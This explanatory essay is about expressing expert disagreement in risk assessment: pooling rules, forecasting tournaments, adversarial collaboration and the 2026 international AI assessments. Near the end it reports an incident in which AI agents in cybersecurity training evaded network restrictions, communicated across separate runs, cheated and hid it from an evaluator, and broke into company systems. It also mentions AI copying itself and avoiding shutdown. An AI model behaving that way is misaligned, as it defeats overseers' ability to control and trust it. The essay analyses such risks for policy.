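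Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, suggest that an evaluator who is unsure whether a model has a 40% chance of producing inaccurate information could give a range of 25–50% instead. They compare the lower end to the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses, and the upper end to the chance of getting heads in one toss. They also want evaluators to state whether the knowledge behind the range is weak, moderate or strong.

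Wilson and colleagues reviewed research on the fairness of hiring software and found that 75% of results included no estimate of how much they might vary. Variation can matter as much as the average. One legal convention treats hiring as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. In their illustration, a tool averages 85% on this measure, but increasing the variation around that average raises the probability of an unfair outcome by more than 60%.

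Under the EU AI Act, which end of a probability range an assessor uses can affect which rules apply to a product. The act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that EU authorities have not set a method for calculating it. A cautious assessor can use the upper bound of the probability, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use the lower. Companies often make this assessment themselves. Software for a use on the act's high-risk list, such as helping judges interpret the law, can be exempt from the high-risk rules if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk.

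The authors call the resulting temptation "risk hacking". A provider could make a harm that is almost certain to happen to somebody look negligible by defining its probability per conversation instead of per year. It could also collect very little data and then report that it had observed no harm.

The choice of bound can strengthen or remove that second incentive. Suppose a provider runs 100 independent, realistic tests and sees no harm. The lower bound is zero, and it would still be zero after 10,000 harmless tests, so if regulators used it, further testing could only hurt the provider. The 95% upper bound falls from about 3% after 100 harmless tests to about 0.03% after 10,000. If regulators used the upper bound, the provider would have a reason to keep testing, though small companies might struggle to pay for it.

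Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. They also argue that the act implicitly puts severity before probability. For example, it bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, without first requiring an estimate of how probable the harm is. A regulator that follows this approach needs probabilities only for systems that could do serious harm, and could require providers of those systems to publish both bounds and explain which one they used.

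## Showing how experts are spread instead of merging them

If a report puts the chance of an attack at 0.1–20%, the ten experts behind it could be spread evenly across that range or split with five at each end. Readers can tell which if the report prints all ten answers, a display called a disagreement distribution. This avoids pooling, which is combining experts' probabilities into one number by a rule such as averaging.

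### Sixteen climate scientists on one chart

For *Subjective judgements by climate experts* (1995), Morgan and Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists. They used expert elicitation, which Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity in their own field, often as probability distributions. One question was how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Morgan and Keith plotted the 16 answers side by side so that readers could compare each scientist's best estimate and range with the others'.

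Fifteen of the 16 scientists expected a few degrees of warming, and their ranges overlapped. The other was almost certain that the warming would be below 1 °C. An average of all 16 would have been only slightly lower than the typical answer, and readers would not have known from it that one scientist rejected what the rest broadly accepted. On most other questions, the scientists disagreed more than the consensus reports of the time suggested.

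Keith argued against routine pooling in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996). His main point was that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If the chair of a climate panel invites three more experts from one school of thought, the panel's average estimate moves toward that school's view without any change in the climate itself.

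Pooling can also produce an estimate that no expert believes. Suppose one engineer expects a cyberattack to cut off a city's power for 2 days and another expects 14 days, while the hospitals have generator fuel for 10. The average is 8 days, so an official who plans for the average will conclude that the hospitals are safe, even though one engineer expects the outage to outlast their fuel. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan favors repeating the whole analysis with each expert's numbers when experts have different models of how something works, and checking whether the disagreement changes the result.

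There is also a good case for pooling experts' estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1999), who review methods for combining experts' distributions, note that people consult several experts to get as much information as possible, particularly when hard data are scarce. If ten people estimate the same thing and their errors are largely independent, many of the errors cancel out, and the average will usually be closer to the truth than a typical panel member's estimate. Averaging therefore suits experts who differ because of independent errors, but it works much less well when they disagree about what should be measured.

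### Three ways to pool ten experts

Suppose a government asks ten experts for the probability that an AI-assisted attack will black out most of the country by 2030. Five computer security specialists say 20%, because they have found ways into the control systems. Five power engineers say 0.1%, because they expect mechanical safety equipment to confine any failure to one region.

Three pooling rules are common. In the formulas, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that n experts give.

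- The average is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n. Here it is (5 × 20% + 5 × 0.1%) ÷ 10, or 10.05%.
- The median is the middle answer once the answers are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle answers if n is even. Here the middle answers are 0.1% and 20%, so the median is also 10.05%.
- The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. Convert each probability to odds, oᵢ = pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ). Multiply the odds together and take the nth root, o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). Then convert back, p = o ÷ (1 + o). A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.1% is odds of about 0.001. With five experts on each side, the pooled odds are √(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.016, which is a probability of about 1.6%.

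Nobody on the panel holds any of these values, and the difference between 10% and 1.6% comes entirely from the choice of rule. If the attack would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is about $1 billion at 10% and about $160 million at 1.6%.

The rules also react differently when the panel changes:

| Panel | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six say 20%, four say 0.1% | 12% | 20% | 2.7% |
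| Five say 20%, five say 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Four say 20%, six say 0.1% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Replacing two security specialists with two engineers moves the median from 20% to 0.1%. On an evenly split panel, a single appointment can determine the median, even though statisticians usually like it because one extreme answer hardly affects it.

The average is steadier, but it barely reflects how small the low answers are. If all five engineers had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, it would still be 10%. The geometric mean is too sensitive to very low answers. If one engineer had said one in a billion and the other nine experts had kept their answers, it would fall from 1.6% to 0.4%. A single answer of zero would make it zero, whatever the others said.

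Mathematicians have reasons for each rule. Averaging gives the same probability as picking one expert at random and believing that person. This is sensible if one group has the right model of the grid and the government has no idea which. The geometric mean handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose investigators find a working attack tool, which multiplies the odds of an attack by ten, as it did in the payments example. The specialists should move to 71% and the engineers to 1%, for an average of 36%. But an official who averaged first and then updated the 10% would get 53%. With the geometric mean, both orders give about 14%.

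Averaging works better when a hazard is split into separate causes. Say the blackout could come from criminals or from a foreign state, but not both. The specialists put the chances at 19% for criminals and 1% for a state, and the engineers put them at 0.01% and 0.09%. The averages for the two causes add up to 10.05%, which matches the average for blackouts as a whole. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.48% for criminals and 0.30% for a state, which add up to 0.78%, half of what the same rule gave for blackouts as a whole. Either rule gives up some kind of consistency, so an organizer who pools estimates should at least name the rule.

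### What each format would print

The formats in the earlier sections would describe this panel as follows:

| Format | What the report might print | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | "Blackout: 4th of 24 hazards" | Neither the probability nor the split |
| Likelihood word | "Unlikely (0–33%)" | A probability below one-third, which is true of both groups |
| Confidence level | "Low confidence" | That the evidence is weak, the experts disagree, or both |
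| Probability range | "0.1–20%" | The lowest and highest answers, if the report states that this is what the ends mean |
| Pooled number | "10%" or "1.6%" | One value that no expert gave |
| Display by group | "Security specialists 20% (5 of 5); power engineers 0.1% (5 of 5)" | Who disagrees and by how much, but not why |

Only the display by group shows that no one on the panel gave a middle estimate. A clause about the safety equipment would explain why, and an official could then ask for the equipment to be tested.

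With ten experts, all this fits on one line. For a larger panel, the report could print the share of each group whose estimates fall in each of a few bands, such as below 1%, 1–10%, 10–50% and above 50%. Four shares for each of 24 hazards would fit on a page, and an official could scan it for hazards with experts in both the lowest and highest bands.

### AI experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants worked in teams from June to October to refine their forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and the organizers gave prizes for good reasoning. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 the organizers rewarded participants for predicting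 what the other experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

These are the median probabilities that 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts gave for two outcomes caused by AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: more than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
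| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters on catastrophe widens over time in percentage points but narrows as a ratio. The difference grows from about a third of a percentage point in 2030 to nearly 10 points in 2100, while the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' falls from 35 to about 6. A report that printed only the differences or only the ratios would show only one of these trends, so it should print the probabilities themselves.

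The median of all 118 answers would mostly reflect the superforecasters' views, because almost three times as many superforecasters as AI experts answered the AI questions. The disagreement can also disappear later, when others cite the result. Saeri and colleagues, introducing their own survey, write that the tournament's forecasters estimated a chance of roughly 3% that AI will cause human extinction this century. That figure is the AI experts' median. They leave out the superforecasters' median, which was about one-eighth as high.

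According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think people may search for evidence that confirms their view, especially when they couldn't be proved wrong for a long time. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

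Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. Hadshar reports that a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labor or transform the world as much. The superforecasters who replied raised their probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

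The groups agreed much more about what to do. When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. A minister who saw only the probabilities might conclude that only one group wanted action. A panel that displays its disagreements about risk should also ask about priorities and show those answers alongside the probabilities.

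### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suggested that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying, or that the experts had rarely met a thoughtful skeptic. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and expected them to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

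An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks the median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, in which each had to summarize the other's view. Their probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 barely converged:

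| Group | Median before | Median after | Lowest and highest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

Even the small movement owed little to the debate, and that spring's news contributed at least as much as the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

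The medians make the groups look more uniform than they were. By the end, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so those two participants were closer to each other than to most of their own groups. The average of all 22 forecasts would be about 12%, roughly half the concerned group's average and 26 times the skeptics'.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was not the main one, because each side could summarize the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and the authors accept that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

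The two groups also did not mainly disagree about the next few years. Participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds, and forecast the most promising ones. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By the study's calculation, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

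Part of the reason is that someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's most important questions were about progress in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics wanted to see whether AI would produce lethal technologies or visibly try to gain power. If a government paid for research on one group's questions, the results might not change the other group's views.

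They disagreed more about the longer term. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. A report's choice of question could make the same 22 people appear more than a hundredfold apart or in rough agreement.

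The last explanation goes beyond AI. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the skeptics wanted demonstrations.

Other adversarial collaborations end in similar ways. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave complicated answers. A panel chair should therefore not expect another round of discussion to remove such a split, and can plan from the start to publish it.

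### A president hears 40% and 95%

In spring 2011, US intelligence analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had a clear picture of him there. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, recount that officials' estimates of the chance he was there ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and that President Obama found the discussion confusing.

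In Mark Bowden's account of the bin Laden raid, *The Finish* (2012), Obama asked why the estimates varied so much. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, explained that the analysts had the same information but different histories. Those who had spent recent years disrupting terrorist plots trusted their own judgment, while those who had lived through the agency's mistake about Iraqi weapons were warier. Obama eventually called the odds fifty-fifty and ordered the raid. Bin Laden was there, but one outcome can't show whether 95% was a better estimate than 40%.

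Friedman and Zeckhauser's conclusions weigh against displaying the spread of expert estimates. They argue that an adviser can always condense a range of probabilities into a single estimate, which is clearer and logically equivalent. They also argue that a statement of confidence is most useful if it indicates how far new information might move that estimate. A president deciding whether to launch a raid will act on some number, even if nobody writes it down. Pooling the analysts' views was also reasonable because they were all interpreting the same photographs and reports.

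However, Obama's 50% didn't come from a pooling rule. The midpoint between 40% and 95% is about 68%, and most of the estimates seem to have been above 50%. "Fifty-fifty" was closer to saying that nobody knew. Because the president was given separate numbers, he had to combine them himself during the meeting. A better briefing could have included the analysts' estimates, Morell's explanation, and a pooled figure with the rule that produced it. An AI panel could do the same, as long as it gives the pooled figure after the individual estimates and not in place of them.

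### Readers who dislike a dispute

In experiments reported in *Conflict Aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people prefer two vague sources that agree to two precise sources that contradict each other, and consider the contradicting sources less credible. An AI panel that publishes a split of 20% and 0.1% may therefore seem less credible than if it had published "0.1–20%".

How expert uncertainty is described affects professionals' decisions too. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked US insurers to price the same risks under different descriptions. In some, experts agreed on a range of probabilities, and in others, each group of experts gave a precise figure but the figures differed. When the experts conflicted, insurers tended to charge more for floods and hurricanes but charged less for house fires, so conflict evidently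 doesn't always make them more cautious.

People's preference for agreement is not a good reason to invent it. If the five specialists and five engineers really disagree, "0.1–20%" is more comfortable than two separate estimates only because readers will assume that all ten experts accept the range. An engineer may reveal the disagreement in an interview, and the panel would then lose credibility both for the dispute and for concealing it. Readers who see two numbers without an explanation may suspect that somebody is incompetent. A sentence explaining that the engineers are relying on safety equipment the specialists haven't tested gives readers a more charitable reason for the difference. The panel could test on officials, before it publishes, whether such a sentence reduces the loss of credibility.

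### Lone dissenters and lopsided panels

A display of expert views can also make a fringe view look like half of a debate. If 15 scientists agree and one doesn't, a report that gives each side a paragraph will mislead its readers. An industry with a product to sell has a strong incentive to supply the dissenter.

Readers can misjudge how much experts agree even when a report prints the number on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants a complete count of how many experts on a panel favored each side of an issue. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement overall than those who saw only the count, and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from those without one. A report with a 15-to-1 split should therefore put the count first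 and give the dissenter's reason in a clause, without a matching quotation from each camp. Morgan and Keith's chart made the split visible at a glance by showing 15 similar ranges and one outlier.

The count depends on whom the organizers invited. The adversarial collaboration had 11 people on each side because the researchers wanted equal teams, so the split doesn't show how common either view is. The tournament's groups weren't random samples either. Readers commenting on the institute's announcement quoted the full report's finding that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have had unusual views.

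The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of experts. The same discussion describes a survey in which members of the public gave probabilities of extinction roughly a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Specialists would probably vary less, but nobody in the discussion could say by how much. If one discipline usually thinks in percentages and another in odds, some of the difference between their estimates could come from the answer format.

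Pooled numbers have all these problems too, and readers can't correct for them. Suppose a minister learns that the blackout panel's organizers found it much easier to recruit security specialists, and thinks a fair panel would have had one for every four engineers. An aide can use the display to calculate the average for such a panel as 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 4%, but couldn't do this with only a pooled figure of 10%.

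The record so far doesn't justify leaving out either experts or superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall on 38 questions. Both underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters.

### Labels that miss the real division

Members of one profession can also disagree, as economists do about jobs. Suppose three of the five security specialists had said 20% and two had said 0.1%, while two of the five engineers had said 20% and three had said 0.1%. The averages for the two disciplines would be 12% and 8%. An official who saw only those averages would see a mild difference between professions and miss that the panel contains two camps about 20 points apart, each including members of both professions.

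Organizers can check for this before they choose labels. The variance of a set of answers is their average squared distance from the mean. It can be split into variance between groups and variance within them. In the original blackout panel, all the variance is between the specialists and the engineers, so profession is the right label. In the mixed panel, profession accounts for only 4% of the variance, so the report should group the experts by something else, such as whether they expect the safety equipment to hold.

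The tournament's labels, "expert" and "superforecaster", describe how people qualified, so they don't fully sort people by their views. Two of the 11 skeptics in the follow-up were domain experts. People seem to divide more by how quickly they think the world can change and how far they trust a long theoretical argument. An economist and a computer scientist who both distrust such arguments may well give similar probabilities, but a table grouped by discipline would separate them.

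Reasons are harder to collect than job titles, and experts may disagree about how to summarize them. A panel can get most of this information by also asking each expert which single finding would change their answer most. If experts with high and low estimates name the same finding, the government knows which study to commission. If they name different ones, as the skeptics and the concerned group largely did, officials will probably have to decide while the experts are still divided.

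## Scenarios and "experts disagree" in current AI assessments

The two main international assessments of AI in 2026 were *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, and the UN panel's preliminary report, published in July. Experts were still divided, and both reports mostly describe the divisions in words such as "experts disagree" and only occasionally give numbers.

### Likelihood words without a key

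The safety report has no scale for likelihood or confidence in its summary, its introduction, or its sections on future capabilities, loss of control and jobs. Bengio and colleagues still use probability terms, writing for example that general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". "Likely" means at least 66% to an IPCC author and 55–80% to a US intelligence analyst. Even if the report defined the word, nobody could show that the claim was wrong, because it has no date and doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range.

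They also grade evidence informally. They call the evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research "mixed", citing a benchmark on which AI agents beat people at two-hour research tasks but had less success with eight-hour ones. Those two results don't conflict. Under the IPCC's rules, the authors would have had to decide whether they had too little evidence or conflicting evidence.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't define a scale either. It lists seven example areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

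- productivity and the wider economy
- the labor market
- chemical and biological misuse
- the environment
- the AI supply chain
- whether governance tools work
- effects on individuals and society

The panel has a mandate to document disagreements, but only one of the seven entries on its list, the one on productivity, mentions competing forecasts. The other six describe research that is missing or thin. Loss of control isn't on the list, although the panel writes elsewhere that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. A hurried official could wrongly conclude from the omission that the panel is confident about loss of control.

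The panel's members express "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (they presumably meant "unanimous"). The panel has only 40 members, so it could report how many endorse each main finding. Some people would call both 39 and 24 endorsements broad agreement, but a minister would treat them very differently.

An official who finds the same warning in both assessments shouldn't count it as two independent opinions. Yoshua Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly.

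The 2026 safety report conveys uncertainty in more ways than the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, scenarios from the OECD, and a list of evidence gaps in each section. They also narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced systems, which dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Lawyers and social scientists do much of the work on those subjects, and the UN panel covers several of them. An official who wants to weigh the safety report's findings on cyberattacks against the panel's on privacy therefore has to compare two documents with no common scale.

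### Four futures and no probabilities

The OECD developed its scenarios in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026). As Bengio and colleagues summarize them, they are:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which leveled off around 1960 |
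| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants, but struggle to learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

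Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and give no probabilities. The report's introduction mentions that most experts expect AI to keep improving, which would make the first scenario a minority view. Without that information, a reader might reasonably assign 25% to each. By July, the UN panel had found that progress had not slowed and was possibly accelerating. The historical parallels make each scenario easier to imagine, but one example per scenario doesn't show how often technologies stall or accelerate.

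Suppose a government could spend $2 billion on a worker retraining program that would save $10 billion if AI progress continues or accelerates, and nothing if it slows or stalls. The program is worth funding if the probability that progress continues or accelerates is above 20%. If economists on a panel put that probability at 15% and computer scientists put it at 60%, they disagree about whether to fund the program, even though all of them could sign a statement that the four scenarios are plausible.

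Scenarios are more useful for testing a plan than for choosing a budget. A system for reporting AI accidents would help in all four of the OECD's scenarios, so a minister can approve it without knowing how probable each one is. The scenarios also include causes that officials can watch for. Falling investment or a shortage of data would suggest a slowdown, while AI systems contributing more to building their successors would suggest acceleration.

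Each expert could have been asked to divide 100 points among the four scenarios, as Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to do with levels of severity, and the results could have been published by discipline. The scenarios would first have needed sharper boundaries, because a system that completes month-long projects but needs detailed instructions and constant checking doesn't fit any of the four descriptions.

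### Where the safety report gives numbers by group

Bengio and colleagues come closest to passing the disagreement test when they discuss whether AI will speed up its own development. They cite a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that a two-year period in the next few years would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Readers can see who disagrees and by how much, at least for the typical member of each group.

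The study also asked forecasters to assume that AI systems do better than human researchers on month-long research projects, and the estimate rose to 18%. The report attributes this figure only to "forecasters", presumably the superforecasters, since the experts had started at 20%. If the experts' estimate barely moved under the same assumption, the two groups mainly disagree about whether AI will become that capable, whereas a jump to 50% would mean they also disagree about what would follow. The report would therefore have been more useful if it had included the experts' second figure, along with the number of forecasters and how widely estimates varied within each group.

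### Who disagrees, how strongly and over what

The UN panel also writes short papers called thematic briefs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026, was the first. This is what readers can learn from four statements about disagreement, one of them from that brief:

| Subject and source | Who disagrees | How strongly | Over what |
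|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Bengio and colleagues) | Economists | "Modest" effects, or significantly lower wages and employment | Whether AI will do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear |
| Loss of control (Bengio and colleagues) | "Some experts" and "others" | "Implausible", or likely enough to merit attention | Future capabilities, how AI systems will tend to behave, and where people will use them |
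| Deepfakes in elections (UN panel, July) | "Some experts" and "others" | Not given | Whether recent cases show AI-enabled interference |
| Human extinction or marginalization (UN panel, September) | "Some experts" and "others" | "Plausible", or "highly unlikely" | Not given |

The statement about jobs is the most informative, but the two camps may not contradict each other. The more worried economists argue that wages and employment will fall if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. An economist who expects modest effects could accept this but doubt that AI will get that far. Their disagreement would then be about AI progress, on which economists have no special expertise.

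The UN panel points to a different explanation, citing a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters about US productivity. The median forecast was growth of 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI progress is rapid. According to a footnote, the vast majority of the disagreement was within scenarios, not between them. Suppose one expert forecasts 0.5% with slow AI progress and 1.2% with rapid progress, and another forecasts 2.0% and 2.7%. Each expert's forecast differs by 0.7 points between scenarios, but even if both knew how fast AI would progress, they would remain 1.5 points apart because they disagree about how the economy will absorb AI.

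The two explanations could both be right, since one concerns wages and employment in the long run and the other concerns productivity by 2030. But a government would fund different research depending on which explanation it believed. To help it choose, a report would need economists to forecast the same quantity for the same date, such as the employment rate in 2035, under the same assumption about AI. Quantities are easy to mix up. The panel's main text presents the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity, but the footnote presents it as overall productivity growth.

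The assessments also interpret similar employment data differently, and neither notes the disagreement. The UN panel contrasts a relative fall of about 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with near-zero effects in Denmark, and takes this as evidence that institutions matter. Bengio and colleagues report national studies from both countries that found no effect on overall employment, and separate studies that found a decline among young workers. On that evidence, the contrast could come from comparing young workers with the whole workforce. If the panel had been required to rate its confidence that institutions explain the difference, it might have considered age as well.

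The statement about loss of control sounds like a clear split, but the two views overlap. An expert who gives a 1% chance to a disaster that could end humanity may well consider it implausible and still think it merits attention. Bengio and colleagues do explain what the experts disagree about. They name three conditions for loss of control: AI systems that are capable enough, a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. A panel could ask for a probability for each condition, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

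| | Capable enough | Harmful tendency | Opportunity | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Expert B | 3% | 20% | 50% | 0.3% |

These invented experts' estimates differ 20-fold, entirely because they disagree about capabilities, so better evidence on how AI systems behave wouldn't bring the estimates closer. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat models and uncertainty estimates among the evidence gaps, so they seem to recognize the need for this kind of analysis.

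Probabilities would help less with the statement about elections. The UN panel describes several cases, including robocalls that used a cloned voice of a head of state to urge people not to vote, and a presidential election that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled. It notes that experts disagree about AI-enabled interference and that the examples "may point to a recurring pattern". The statement combines at least three disputes, over whether AI produced the material, whether a platform's algorithms spread it, and whether it changed any votes. A forensic analyst could help determine whether AI was used, but only someone who studies voters could say much about the effect on votes. The panel would have to note, for each case, which of these points experts contest.

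The September brief is the least informative of the four. According to the brief, some experts consider human marginalization or extinction plausible, while others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely" (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*). A probability of 3% could fit both descriptions. On the British intelligence scale, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, so a British official could conclude that even the dismissive experts see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

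The brief adds, fairly, that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists, but even unreliable estimates show the disagreement better than its wording does. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The panel could have reported both numbers with a warning that nobody can check them yet.

### A dispute about what happened

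The brief concerns a real incident in which AI agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

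The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief neither predicts such a loss nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is a careful position, but it is equally consistent with a probability of 0.1% or 50%.

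A number would have been hard to compare with the safety report anyway, because the two assessments define loss of control differently. Under the brief's definition, people have lost control if they can't reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Under the safety report's definition, AI systems have to be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control has to be extremely costly or impossible. People stopped the Hugging Face incident, so it doesn't meet the second definition, but someone could argue that it briefly met the first. Experts who agreed about the future could still give very different probabilities under the two definitions.

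The press release draws two lessons from the incident. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that companies' current training methods can give agents their own goals and teach them to hide what they do. The release doesn't indicate how confident the panel is in the second lesson or whether all its members accept it.

Tucker and colleagues reject it, arguing that the agents did what their developers had built them to do. In their view, if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces its rules, a harmful shortcut is the logical result. They blame corporate conduct, and think companies' legal liability already gives governments enough reason to act without relying on a contested story about catastrophe.

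A likelihood scale could not show this disagreement, which is about who is responsible and what kind of problem the incident was. The disagreement matters for policy because one side would change how companies train AI and the other would make them pay for the damage. The probability of a catastrophe still matters under the second approach. As the brief points out, some losses could be too large for a single company to cover, so a government that relies on liability has to decide how much insurance to demand.

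Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a related criticism of the July report's definition of AI, which represents the consensus of 40 experts. He argues that the definition avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the systems, and that this attempt at neutrality is itself political. If he is right, the panel's members settled a dispute about responsibility before assessing any evidence. A panel could reduce this risk by printing the main alternative to a contested definition or explanation, with a line on what each would mean for policy.

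### What developers "could not rule out"

AI companies also describe risks in words without tying them to probabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. If one company's testers put the chance of meaningful help at 2% and another's put it at 40%, both could truthfully write that they couldn't rule it out.

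The phrase works reasonably well as a trigger for action, because a company that adds safeguards whenever it can't exclude a danger doesn't need its experts to agree on a probability. It works badly for a government deciding which of two models to examine first. Readers also can't tell from it whether the company's biologists and its software engineers disagreed.

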